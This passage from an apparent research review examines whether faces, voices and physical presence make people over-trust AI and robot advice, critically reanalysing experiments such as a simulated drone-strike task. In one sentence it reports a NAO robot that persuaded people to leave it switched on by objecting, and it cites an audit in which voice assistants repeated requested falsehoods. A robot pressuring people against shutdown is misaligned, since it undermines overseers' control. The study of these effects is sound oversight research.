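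*Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, looked for the same curve in the pooled results of 49 earlier studies with a total of 3,556 participants. The studies contained 131 evaluations of robots on the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. More human-like robots were better liked, but the curve levelled off about 75% of the way up the anthropomorphism scale. Moving robots seemed more human-like than still ones but were no better liked, and movement did not change the shape of the curve.

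Mara and colleagues found no dip in liking, but their data could not rule one out among very human-like robots. Hardly any robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for anthropomorphism, and the highest score was 4.14. The curve therefore levels off close to where the data end. Anthropomorphism also explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between samples, so other features of the robots or studies mattered far more. Half of the samples had 21 people or fewer.

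These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Mathur and colleagues. The bottom of the valley in Mathur's data lies 38% of the way along their scale of human-likeness, while the median robot in the meta-analysis lies 40% of the way along the Godspeed scale. If the scales were equivalent, Mara and colleagues should have seen the dip in the middle of their data. One possible reason for the difference is that Mathur's participants also rated real human faces, which may have made lifelike robots seem more mechanical by comparison. Another is that they judged photographs of expressionless faces, whereas most robots in the meta-analysis moved. Also, one third of the ratings in the meta-analysis were of NAO, a small humanoid robot that people liked more than the average robot.

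Neither study settles how people respond to avatars, since Mara and colleagues excluded them and Mathur and colleagues used photographs of robots and people. The uncanny valley may no longer be a problem for still images. Nightingale and Farid concluded in 2022 that image generators had passed through it, and Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, also say current techniques can cross it. An animated avatar is harder to get right because its movements and speech must also be convincing.

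### Whether people take more advice from a face

Trust in an adviser's competence is easier to study when its advice can be wrong. In *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation* (Kulms and Kopp, 2016), 55 people played a Tetris-like puzzle game with a computer partner. Both players placed blocks on a board and earned points together for filling rows. Some participants played with a virtual person called Sam, who blinked and breathed beside the board, while the others played with what was presented simply as a computer.

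At nine points in three games, the partner offered to suggest where to put the next block. Participants could ignore the offer, or look at the suggestion and then adopt or reject it. Half the participants received the most efficient move the program could find, and the other half the least efficient one, which left gaps in the rows.

Participants tried Sam's advice sooner than the computer's, first asking for a suggestion after an average of 1.21 offers compared with 1.81 (η² = 0.11, meaning that whether Sam or the computer made the offers accounted for about 11% of the variation). They also ignored fewer of Sam's offers, 2.96 out of nine compared with 4.04, though this difference could be due to chance. People may have found it harder to ignore someone who seemed to be speaking to them.

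Whether people adopted a suggestion after seeing it depended mainly on its quality. Of the suggestions they looked at, people with the good adviser adopted an average of 4.44 and rejected 0.85, while people with the bad adviser adopted 0.85 and rejected 4.93. They therefore accepted roughly 84% of the good suggestions they saw and 15% of the bad ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2, compared with about 0.4 for the harder tasks in Berger and colleagues' analysis. Good advice also raised ratings of the partner's competence from 2.33 to 3.29 out of 5.

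Kulms and Kopp report that Sam's presence did not significantly affect how many suggestions people adopted, and they conclude that the figure's early advantage did not last. This is only weak evidence that a face does no harm. About 14 people received bad advice from Sam and 13 from the plain computer, and experiments with groups that small usually fail to detect differences of less than about one standard deviation.

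Kulms and Kopp's later experiment separates trust from reliance more directly. *More human-likeness, more trust?* (2019) compared a computer, a virtual figure and a human as partners in a cooperative task. Participants reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but their decisions to adopt advice depended only on its quality. With only a questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that a human-like appearance would lead people to follow more advice.

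*Brains or Beauty* suggests that looks can affect decisions. In its experiment, people used virtual agents that differed in physical attractiveness and reliability to find answers to questions. Attractiveness had more effect than reliability on how much people trusted an agent and how accurate they thought it was. The effect on perceived accuracy is much closer to a true halo effect than a rating of a photograph is. People behaved in ways that showed trust in reliable agents only when those agents were also attractive.

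The difference may come from how easily people could check the advice. A player in the puzzle game could see that a suggested move would leave a gap and reject it, whatever Sam looked like. A factual answer is usually harder to check at a glance, so people may rely more on their impression of whoever gives it. The experiments also made different comparisons. Kulms and Kopp compared a figure with no figure, while the attractiveness experiment compared one figure with another. An unattractive avatar could lower trust in good answers even if an attractive one earned no more trust than plain text.

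Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021) found that participants sometimes chose an avatar's suggested answer, which could be wrong, even when they were fairly certain that their own was right. People's trust in an avatar also depended on their experience with other avatars. The experiment varied how cooperative the avatars were, so it can't show whether people would have accepted the same suggestions as often in text.

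A talking avatar's voice may matter as much as its face. *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI* reports two online experiments that varied an AI system's name, appearance, voice and communication style, and it identifies voice and communication style as significant influences.

### A hospital avatar

Boumans and colleagues' avatar uses a language model and appears as a nurse on a 24-inch touchscreen, which hospital staff can wheel to a patient's bed. When a patient asks a question, the software adds text from a hospital brochure to the language model's instructions, so the answer draws on the hospital's own information. The answer also appears as text at the bottom of the screen.

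The researchers recruited 165 adults over 40 in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States and showed them two videos, each just over a minute long. In the first, the avatar answered questions about a hip replacement, and participants imagined being the patient. In the second, it answered questions about delirium after surgery, and participants imagined being a patient's relative. After each video, they rated statements such as "I can rely on the agent" from 0 to 6.

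Trust averaged 3.92 when participants imagined being the patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a relative (d = 0.64). The researchers had expected the opposite. Patients might be more cautious because they have more to lose. But the medical topic changed along with the role, and everyone saw the hip video first, so participants may instead have found the delirium answers more convincing or become used to the avatar by the second video.

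Participants trusted the avatar moderately but did not find it very human. They gave it only 2.12 for natural appearance and 1.53 for emotional intelligence, but 4.25 for performance. This suggests that an avatar can seem competent without seeming lifelike. It does not show that the avatar increased trust, because nobody saw the same answers without it. Participants were also told in the introduction that the answers would use information from the hospital, which is a good reason to trust them regardless of the avatar.

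Boumans and colleagues also asked which parts of the display added to trust. The written answer scored highest, at 4.42, and the nurse's uniform lowest, at 3.43. This could mean people care more about being able to read the advice than about who seems to give it. But Nisbett and Wilson found that people are often wrong about what has influenced them, so the uniform's low score is weak evidence that it had no effect.

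The study also provides little evidence about reliance. Participants watched someone else talk to the avatar, had no decision to make and were shown no wrong answers to catch. Only three of the 165 had a low level of education, although patients who find medical information hard to judge may be the most likely to depend on such a system.

### Evidence on missed errors

There is clearer evidence that faces change people's ratings than that they change decisions. Synthetic faces look slightly more trustworthy than real ones, people in Kulms and Kopp's 2019 experiment reported more trust in human-like partners, and attractive agents seemed more accurate. As for decisions, players in Mathur and Reichling's study sent less money to eerie robots, Sam's partners asked for advice sooner, and attractiveness affected trusting behaviour in the question-answering task. In both of Kulms and Kopp's experiments,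 however, whether people adopted advice depended mainly on its quality.

None of these experiments shows that adding a face made people worse at catching errors. The attractiveness result is the best reason to suspect that it does, since people who judge accuracy by looks will probably miss some mistakes. A face might also matter more over time, because experiments such as *Almost Human* suggest that trust in a human-like agent falls less as its advice gets worse.

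To test the effect on missed errors directly, experimenters would have to give people the same language-model answers, some of them wrong, as text, as speech or through a speaking avatar. They would then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Comparing the speech and avatar groups would isolate the effect of the face. The experiment would need to be much larger than the puzzle study. If people accept 30% of wrong answers without a face and 40% with one, and each person judges one wrong answer, it would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each person judged many answers.

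## Voices

Avatars usually speak, so some of the effect of a talking face may come from its voice. Many other systems, such as smart speakers and chatbots in voice mode, have a voice but no face. The words may be the same as they would be in text, but people hear them spoken in a certain tone and at a certain speed, by what seems to be a person.

### Why speech might change trust

People judge how sure a speaker is partly from tone and pace. A pharmacist who slows down and says "um" before naming a dose seems less sure of it than one who answers at once in a level voice. Speech software can produce the same level voice whether the language model's answer is right or wrong, so listeners may hear confidence that has no basis. The larger experiments comparing speech with text used one voice each and didn't vary how confident it sounded, so they can't show whether this happens.

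A voice also implies a speaker, and listeners may attribute knowledge to whatever is talking. Researchers have found that adding a voice makes a system seem slightly more human, but it is less clear that this is why people believe its answers.

Finally, the psychologist Sonja Utz points out that inconsistencies are easier to find in writing than in speech, because a reader can look back at an earlier sentence while a listener has to remember it. She also suggests that people in conversation assume that what they hear is true, without asking for sources. Experiments with false answers provide some evidence that errors are harder to notice in speech, but they don't isolate the cause.

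People can also become more doubtful when information is hard to take in. USC Today describes research by Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz, who found that information seems less true when the recording is poor. If speech were simply harder to take in than text, people should believe it less. Clear synthetic speech, however, may be easy to follow phrase by phrase but still hard to check as a whole.

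### Adding a voice to written answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,165 American adults. Participants clicked a button to ask an imitation language model 20 set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking, such as how hot chicken needs to get, and received prewritten answers. Half only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers separately varied whether the answers opened with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

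After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system as a whole.

| Rating | Adding a voice | Saying "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | Higher | No overall effect; higher for medicines, lower for careers |
| Risk if the answer is wrong | No effect found | No overall effect; lower for medicines, higher for careers |
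| Intention to check the answer | No effect found | No effect found |
| Trustworthiness of the system | No effect found | No effect found |
| Anthropomorphism | Higher | No effect found |

The effect on perceived accuracy was small. Based on the coefficients, a typical participant would call about 38% of the answers "completely accurate" with the voice and 33% without it. The voice raised the anthropomorphism score by about 0.7 points out of 25.

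The precision Cohn and colleagues report for the accuracy effect (z = 22.95) is hard to believe, given how much ratings differed between participants. Their later paper, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026), reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants and found a similar-sized effect with far more uncertainty (p < 0.05). The voice raised accuracy ratings by a similar amount in every age group, although the youngest adults gave lower ratings overall. It also raised ratings of the system's competence, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

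The risk question measured how much an error would matter, not how likely one was. In terms of Wagner and Nayyar's definition of overtrust, the voice slightly lowered people's estimate of the chance of error but did not change their estimate of the harm. People also said they were just as willing to check the answers. That is mildly reassuring for oversight, though saying so takes much less effort than checking.

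The results for "I" are weaker. Cohn and colleagues speculate that the word made the system seem like an expert on medicines but made its career advice seem more like an opinion. Both effects were tiny, and the researchers found them only when they looked at each topic separately. The word also appeared just once in each answer, in an opening phrase that participants may have stopped noticing.

The experiment can't show whether a voice leads people to miss errors, because the researchers didn't vary whether the answers were right. It also doesn't test what happens when speech passes too quickly to check, since people who heard the voice could also read the text. People using a smart speaker often have nothing to read.

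### False answers read aloud

The best evidence on wrong answers comes from *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024). In two online experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany, half the participants read answers in the style of search-engine results and half heard the same words from a smart speaker. Each person received six answers, three accurate and three containing false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

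| Estimated credibility (1–7) | Read as text | Heard from smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accurate answers | 5.73 | 5.85 |
| First experiment, false answers | 5.16 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, accurate answers | 5.75 | 5.86 |
| Second experiment, false answers | 5.25 | 5.55 |

In both experiments, people found false answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them (d = 0.24 and 0.23), but the difference for accurate answers could be due to chance. Listeners still rated false answers as less credible than accurate ones, but the gap was more than a third smaller than for readers. These figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

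A voice may therefore have a different effect from the friendly face in the worked example, which made the user accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If speech makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, it does harm even when the system is very reliable. Suppose the user in that example again accepts 80% of right answers, but a voice raises acceptance of wrong ones from 30% to 40%. The user's score falls from 76 to 72 with the adviser that is right 60 times in 100, and from 79 to 78 with the adviser that is right 90 times in 100, and this voice would not improve the score at any level of reliability.

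However, Gaiser and Utz measured credibility ratings, not decisions. Accurate answers already scored nearly 6 out of 7, which left less room for a voice to raise their ratings. That limit may partly explain why people seemed less able to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

Speech may also weaken the effect of leaving out a source. In the first experiment, people found written answers less credible when they named no source than when they named a reputable one (5.37 against 5.65), but found spoken answers about equally credible either way (5.79 against 5.80). The second experiment did not confirm this effect of speech, although people again found unsourced answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them. Gaiser later wrote a doctoral thesis on smart speakers. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from IWM, the research institute where she worked, reports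 her finding that users rarely question the answers they receive.

The comparison also changed more than the sound, because participants believed they were judging either a smart speaker or a search engine and may think differently about the two products. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared a voice assistant with a text chatbot and a static encyclopaedia page, using accurate and partly inaccurate information. People found the same information more credible from either conversational system than from the encyclopaedia. Since the text chatbot had this effect without a voice, some of the apparent effect of voice may come from the conversational format.

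That could explain why the voice had an effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, where both groups used a chat window. The effect for the smart speaker was about a quarter of a standard deviation, although the two experiments used different scales.

Other studies have found that speech does little to increase trust, or that it lowers it. Sun et al. (2024) delivered health information from the same language model through text, speech and an embodied interface, and people trusted it most as text. According to *Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces* (2023), a summary of the project, only 20 people took part, and each used all three interfaces. Trying them one after another may have made people notice how much easier text is to check, a comparison that people who only hear a voice don't get to make.

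Tessitore and colleagues had people complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or speech. The speech group reported more general trust in technological systems (p = 0.019), but the groups did not differ reliably in how truthful they found ChatGPT or how much they doubted its accuracy. The questionnaire had nine items, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. It would also be strange for a short session to change people's general trust in technology without changing their opinions of the system they used.

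### Enjoyment and security risk

A pleasant voice could also make people feel safer without making the system seem more capable. Andrew Chen, a business professor at the University of Kansas, and his team surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa for *Sounds Good and Feels Better*, a paper in the journal *Information & Management* that the university publicised in October 2026. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and users who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

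The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates how well a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations between people's answers. In their model, human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with no direct link between the two. The relationship was also curved, with perceived risk falling faster as people felt more comfortable.

A survey of existing users can't show that this chain is causal. People may describe their assistant as more human-like because they already enjoy it, and people who worry about security may enjoy it less. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to different voices. The headline also goes further than the survey, which measured perceived risk, not whether people ignored warnings or took fewer precautions.

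Perceived security risk is also different from perceived competence. Someone may believe a smart speaker is secure but bad at arithmetic, or that it answers well but sends household recordings to advertisers. The Kansas result is therefore not evidence that a human-like voice makes answers seem more accurate. It could still matter for oversight, because a person who feels safe with an assistant may give it access to an email account or a bank card, and its mistakes can then do more damage.

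AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce* (2024) summarises earlier research that suggested a similar chain. Participants listened to clips of Alexa, Google Home and Siri. Those who found the voice more human-like tended to feel that someone was present, find the assistant friendlier and feel safer. That research also relied on structural equation modelling, so it has the same weakness as the Kansas survey.

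### Natural, synthetic and hesitant voices

Cohn and colleagues review earlier research showing that a recorded human voice often makes a system seem more human than a synthetic one does. In their own experiment, a synthetic voice raised ratings of human-likeness compared with text. They warn that the same voice might lower those ratings if people compared it directly with a human speaker.

Listeners' beliefs about a voice can matter separately from its sound. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people but gave two groups different information about where it came from. Those who knew that AI had produced it reported less need to check its facts. This suggests that labelling audio as AI-generated may not make listeners more careful, and it fits the idea that some people expect machines to be more accurate than humans. But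 a study of 60 listeners and one podcast is weak evidence for a general rule.

The best behavioural evidence on different voices comes from an investment game by Torre and colleagues (2018), which Cohn and colleagues describe. People invested more money with a system that had a standard southern English accent than with systems that had accents from places such as Liverpool or Birmingham, but only when the system gave them good returns. As in the game with robot faces, people may have invested because they thought their partner was generous rather than competent.

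There is much less evidence about hesitation. Speech engineers have used pauses and changes in vocal effort to try to make synthetic voices sound unsure. Cohn and colleagues recommend such cues for answers that may be wrong, but their experiment did not include a hesitant voice, so it can't show whether listeners would respond as intended.

An "um" before an answer may suggest to listeners that the system is unsure, but it may also make the system sound more like a person thinking, which could increase their trust. The effect probably also depends on whether the voice hesitates more before wrong answers than before right ones, since random hesitation wouldn't help people tell them apart. Saying "I'm not certain about this dose" is less ambiguous than a pause, but a listener may still forget it by the end of a long answer.

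### Voice modes after GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that could hold spoken conversations, noted that language models sometimes give false information and that a human-like voice might make this worse, "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust". OpenAI presented this as a possibility, not a measured effect.

The same section of the report covered emotional reliance, which has received much attention since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, reports that OpenAI's researchers heard early testers say things like "This is our last day together" to the model. A person can become attached to a system without believing it is good at medicine, so these remarks don't show that the warning about miscalibrated trust was right.

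Later experiments with spoken language models have mostly measured things other than trust in competence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. This design could show whether the effect of a voice fades as people get used to it, but the paper examines whether people prefer emotional support from AI or from other people, not whether they notice wrong answers.

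In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who debated with a language model by voice changed their minds more than a control group did (p = 0.002). So did groups who debated in writing. The researchers compared each group with the control group, so these results don't show that speech was more persuasive than text. People in the voice group could also see a transcript, which removes one of the main differences between hearing and reading.

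Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model was assigned one side, the other side or no side. Opinions moved in favour of feminism even when it was assigned no side. The model almost always flattered or accommodated people, but this was associated only with how they experienced the conversation, not with changes of opinion. This is some evidence against the idea that people believe a voice more because it is pleasant. But everyone in the experiment used speech, and being persuaded about a political question is different from accepting a factual mistake.

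None of these experiments compared how often people acted on wrong answers they heard with how often they acted on the same answers in writing. The credibility ratings that Gaiser and Utz collected are the closest substitute, but they come from short prewritten clips, not conversations with a modern voice mode.

Current voice modes can produce false statements. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), of the misinformation monitoring company NewsGuard, prompted three of them to repeat false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50% of the time, while Amazon's Alexa+ refused every time. The researchers deliberately asked for falsehoods, so these figures don't show how often the systems mislead someone who asks an honest question. The audit also didn't measure how many listeners would have believed the claims.

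## Physical presence and humanoid shape

Unlike a chatbot, a humanoid receptionist in a hospital lobby is in the room with the visitor and looks roughly like a person. Either difference could change how much the visitor trusts its directions.

Researchers can separate the effects of presence and shape by varying each independently. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports an experiment that did this. Participants had a coach that was a person, the small humanoid NAO or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, either beside them or on live video from the next room. Each of the six groups had only ten people, so the experiment could detect only very large differences. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied presence alone or shape alone.

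### Why a body in the room might matter

A robot in the room may influence people without seeming any more competent. A life-sized machine two metres away is harder to ignore than a figure on a screen, and refusing its request may feel rude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes two experiments that suggest robots can exert this kind of social pressure. In one, people were more likely to leave a NAO robot switched on if it objected to being switched off. In the other, people felt more moral pressure when a robot made eye contact, and the robot was better at getting them to donate.

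Social pressure matters for oversight, because a supervisor sometimes has to overrule or stop a machine, but it isn't evidence that people think the machine is good at its job. Many robot experiments measure compliance, meaning whether people do what a robot asks, and people can comply out of politeness. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), for example, a robot enters the room when participants think the experiment is over and asks them to volunteer for a 300-question survey. The researchers count how many questions each person agrees to answer. Someone could agree to answer all 300 without thinking the robot is competent.

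Physical presence could also make people think a system is more competent. A robot that crosses a lobby without bumping into anyone has shown that it can do something difficult, and visitors may assume that its answers are equally good. That would be a mistake if one program controls its movement and another controls its speech.

### Unusual requests from a robot in the room

In the best-known experiment on presence, by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), people helped a humanoid robot move books around, with the robot either in the room or on live video. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, notes that the robot communicated only through gestures. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* describes a version of the task with 22 people in each condition and a robot called Nico, which had only an upper body.

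People greeted the robot and cooperated with its ordinary requests whether it was in the room or on video. But when it asked them to throw books into a bin, they were more likely to do so if it was in the room, where they also kept a greater distance from it. The difference remained when the researchers added information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to gestures being harder to understand on a flat screen.

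Bainbridge and colleagues treated willingness to carry out the unusual request as a measure of trust. People may have thrown the books away because they assumed the robot had a good reason, which would be trust in its competence. But they may have doubted the request and complied only because refusing felt awkward. The greater distance they kept suggests that they treated the robot somewhat as they would a person, which could support either explanation.

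Li's review, *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), covers 33 experiments that compared robots in the room with robots or virtual characters on screens. Robots were generally more persuasive when physically present, and people judged them more favourably. People also tended to perform better with a robot in the room than with the same robot on video. Li concluded that sharing a room with the robot was the important factor, not whether the robot had a physical body. A real robot shown on video seems to have little advantage over an animated character.

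Li recorded the direction of each effect, which shows how consistent the results are but not how large. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports such a count for 12 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on video. Of the 39 effects in those studies, 79% favoured the robot in the room and 10% favoured the video. This kind of count gives a small improvement in how much people enjoyed the interaction the same weight as a large change in how many people followed bad advice.

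A robot's physical presence can be useful when it gives good advice. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles with no advice, random advice or tailored advice. The tailored advice came from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room, and having the robot in the room helped people learn. A human shape doesn't seem necessary for this benefit. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* describes an experiment in which a wheeled robot coached 32 adults through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They performed better and found the robot more helpful when it was in the room.

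Other comparisons have found little difference between physical and virtual robots. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* also cites a review of 23 studies on whether robots encourage helpful behaviour. In 22% of the studies, the robot being physical or virtual had no association with helpful behaviour, and 26% found mixed effects. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, cite experiments in which children's trust in physical and virtual robots differed little or not at all. They note that small samples could explain some of these results.

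### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how presence affects people's ability to reject wrong answers, which none of these comparisons shows. Its two experiments simulated drone warfare. The researchers designed the task to make people decide under uncertainty while thinking about serious consequences, not to resemble real military procedures. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

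Each participant completed 12 trials. In each trial, eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed past, each for 0.65 seconds. A tick on a photograph meant that enemies were there, and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the trial continued in five steps:

1. The participant said whether the photograph had shown enemies or civilians.
2. The participant rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
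3. The robot agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot commented on the new answer, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot told participants that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the final decisions were theirs. In fact, it couldn't process the images. It disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of whether they were right. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had no direct way of discovering this.

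The first experiment tested physical presence. The robot was a RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with a moving body and a face projected from inside its head. Of the 135 university students who took part, 66 sat two metres from the real robot. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height and about the same distance. Both versions spoke, gestured and changed expression in the same way, so this comparison isolates the effect of presence better than comparing a robot with a text box would.

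The second experiment tested shape, using 423 American adults online. Its main results were similar.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

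The drop in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Averaged over all trials, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment and from 65% to about 53% in the second, so people would have done better by ignoring the robot.

Holbrook and colleagues found no sign that the physical robot influenced people's answers or decisions to fire more than the projected one did. However, each group faced only about 400 disagreements, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points and doesn't show that presence has no effect. The researchers also suggest that both versions may have seemed so human-like that physical presence could add little.

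The results may conflict with those of Bainbridge and colleagues because the two studies involved different kinds of decision. In Bainbridge's study, a robot asked participants to throw books away, and people may find it harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them. In the drone task, people had to work out what they had seen, and a physical robot's opinion is no better evidence about a photograph than a projected robot's.

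### Three shapes, nearly the same influence

In the second experiment, people saw one of three robots on their own computer screens. One was the animated humanoid from the earlier experiment. Another was a motionless machine with cameras that spoke in the same voice and made the same kinds of comments about people's choices. The third looked like that machine and explained the task aloud, but then gave its opinions only in a text box and didn't respond to people's choices.

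| | Talking humanoid | Talking machine | Machine with text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 139 | 138 |
| Answers reversed after disagreement | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |
| Rated anthropomorphism (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |

The talking humanoid had no more influence than the talking machine. Both changed people's answers slightly more often than the machine with the text box, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as a modest effect of human-like conversation, largely independent of physical shape. Their statistical model supports a difference, but it compares the groups on the gap between people's reactions to disagreement and to agreement. The differences of three or four percentage points in reversals alone could easily be due to chance, since each group faced only about 850 disagreements.

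Even if those differences are real, they are small compared with the influence of all three robots. People changed nearly two-thirds of the answers that the text-box machine disputed, so removing the humanoid body, the gestures and most of the conversation would have prevented very few errors. Protecting people from a faulty adviser would therefore take much more than changing its shape. Holbrook and colleagues point out, however, that a small effect could still matter if many people made such decisions.

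The experiment can't show how much people would trust a system with no human-like cues, because even the text-box machine introduced itself and explained the task aloud. Participants rated all three robots near the middle of the anthropomorphism scale. Comparing a humanoid with an unnamed line of text might have produced a larger effect.

### Whether people were wrong to defer

The robot's advice was worthless, so people clearly trusted it more than its ability justified, though it is less clear that they should have known this. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot is independently right 80% of the time, they will disagree in four or five trials out of 12 on average. This robot disagreed in six, a difference too small for anyone to notice. It also agreed with everyone in a practice trial, which may have made a good first impression.

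But participants also had no evidence that the robot was accurate. It had told them only that its software could process such images and that it could be wrong. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at this task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. They seem to have based their ratings of the robot on what they expected a machine to be good at.

The published percentages for the first experiment can be used to estimate how well people could tell when the robot was right to disagree with them. Each question had only two possible answers, so the robot was right whenever it disputed a wrong one. If people's first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as overall, the percentages imply that they gave up about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones when the robot disagreed. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5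 and a threshold (c) of about −0.3.

Berger and colleagues' participants had a similar sensitivity (about 0.4) but a threshold of about +0.6. Both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad, but people in the drone task accepted far more of both.

These estimates are rough. The same calculation for the second experiment implies that people reversed right answers slightly more often than wrong ones (70% and 62%), whereas Holbrook and colleagues' statistical analysis showed that people were less likely to reverse right answers. In both experiments, people reversed more than half of their right answers when the robot disputed them.

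The difference from Berger and colleagues' results probably comes more from the task than from the robot's body, since the text-box machine had nearly as much influence as the humanoid. People in the drone task saw the symbol for less than a second and couldn't look at it again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. They had only a weak memory to check the robot's opinion against, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion can look at the photograph again.

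People were more likely to change their answer when they were less confident in it. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. Those who switched were no more confident in the new answer than in the old one, which means many followed the robot while still unsure that it was right. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points. The robot's opinions were random, so they made people more confident as well as less accurate.

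People were also more reluctant to change an answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and didn't want to kill, even in a simulation. The finding suggests that people may resist advice more when following it would do obvious harm. This resistance may protect them less when the harm comes from not acting.

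### Rated intelligence and deference

After the task, participants rated the robot on the Godspeed scales. In both experiments, people who rated it more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers and decisions about firing. In the second experiment, people also deferred more if they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people followed the robot at least partly because they believed it was competent, not merely because they wanted to conform or obey.

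This is some of the best evidence for the last step in the chain from human-like cues to reliance. The same experiment provides little evidence for the earlier step from appearance to assumed competence. People didn't rate the humanoid as more intelligent than either machine, and the talking machine had the highest average rating. In the first experiment, people rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 versus 3.86, p = 0.039), but this difference had no detectable effect on decisions.

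The link between rated intelligence and deference may not be causal. Participants rated the robot after 12 trials, so someone who had repeatedly followed it may have called it intelligent to justify doing so. Ratings of intelligence, likeability and other qualities also tended to be correlated, so the intelligence score may partly reflect a general good impression. An experimenter could test whether perceived intelligence affects deference by telling some participants before the task that the robot had performed badly, then comparing how often they and the other participants deferred.

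### Pooled studies of human-like robots

A single experiment with three robots can't settle whether shape matters in general. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) searched more than 4,800 articles for a meta-analysis of human-like robot design and combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The studies varied how robots looked, moved, communicated or were introduced to people. TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), a press release about the work, gives the main results:

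| Outcome | Effect of human-like design |
|---|---|
| How people perceive the robot | Positive |
| Attitudes towards it | Positive |
| Emotional reactions | Positive |
| Behaviour towards it | Positive |
| Perceived safety | No evidence of a benefit |
| Performance on joint tasks | No evidence of a benefit |

The results for perception and joint performance are the most relevant to oversight. A human-like robot may seem more intelligent or likeable without helping people do the job any better. This fits the worked example of the friendly face, in which being more willing to follow advice helped the user when the advice was good and hurt them when it was bad. A positive effect on behaviour is harder to interpret, because behaviour can include approaching a robot or talking to it for longer, neither of which shows that people accept more of its mistakes.

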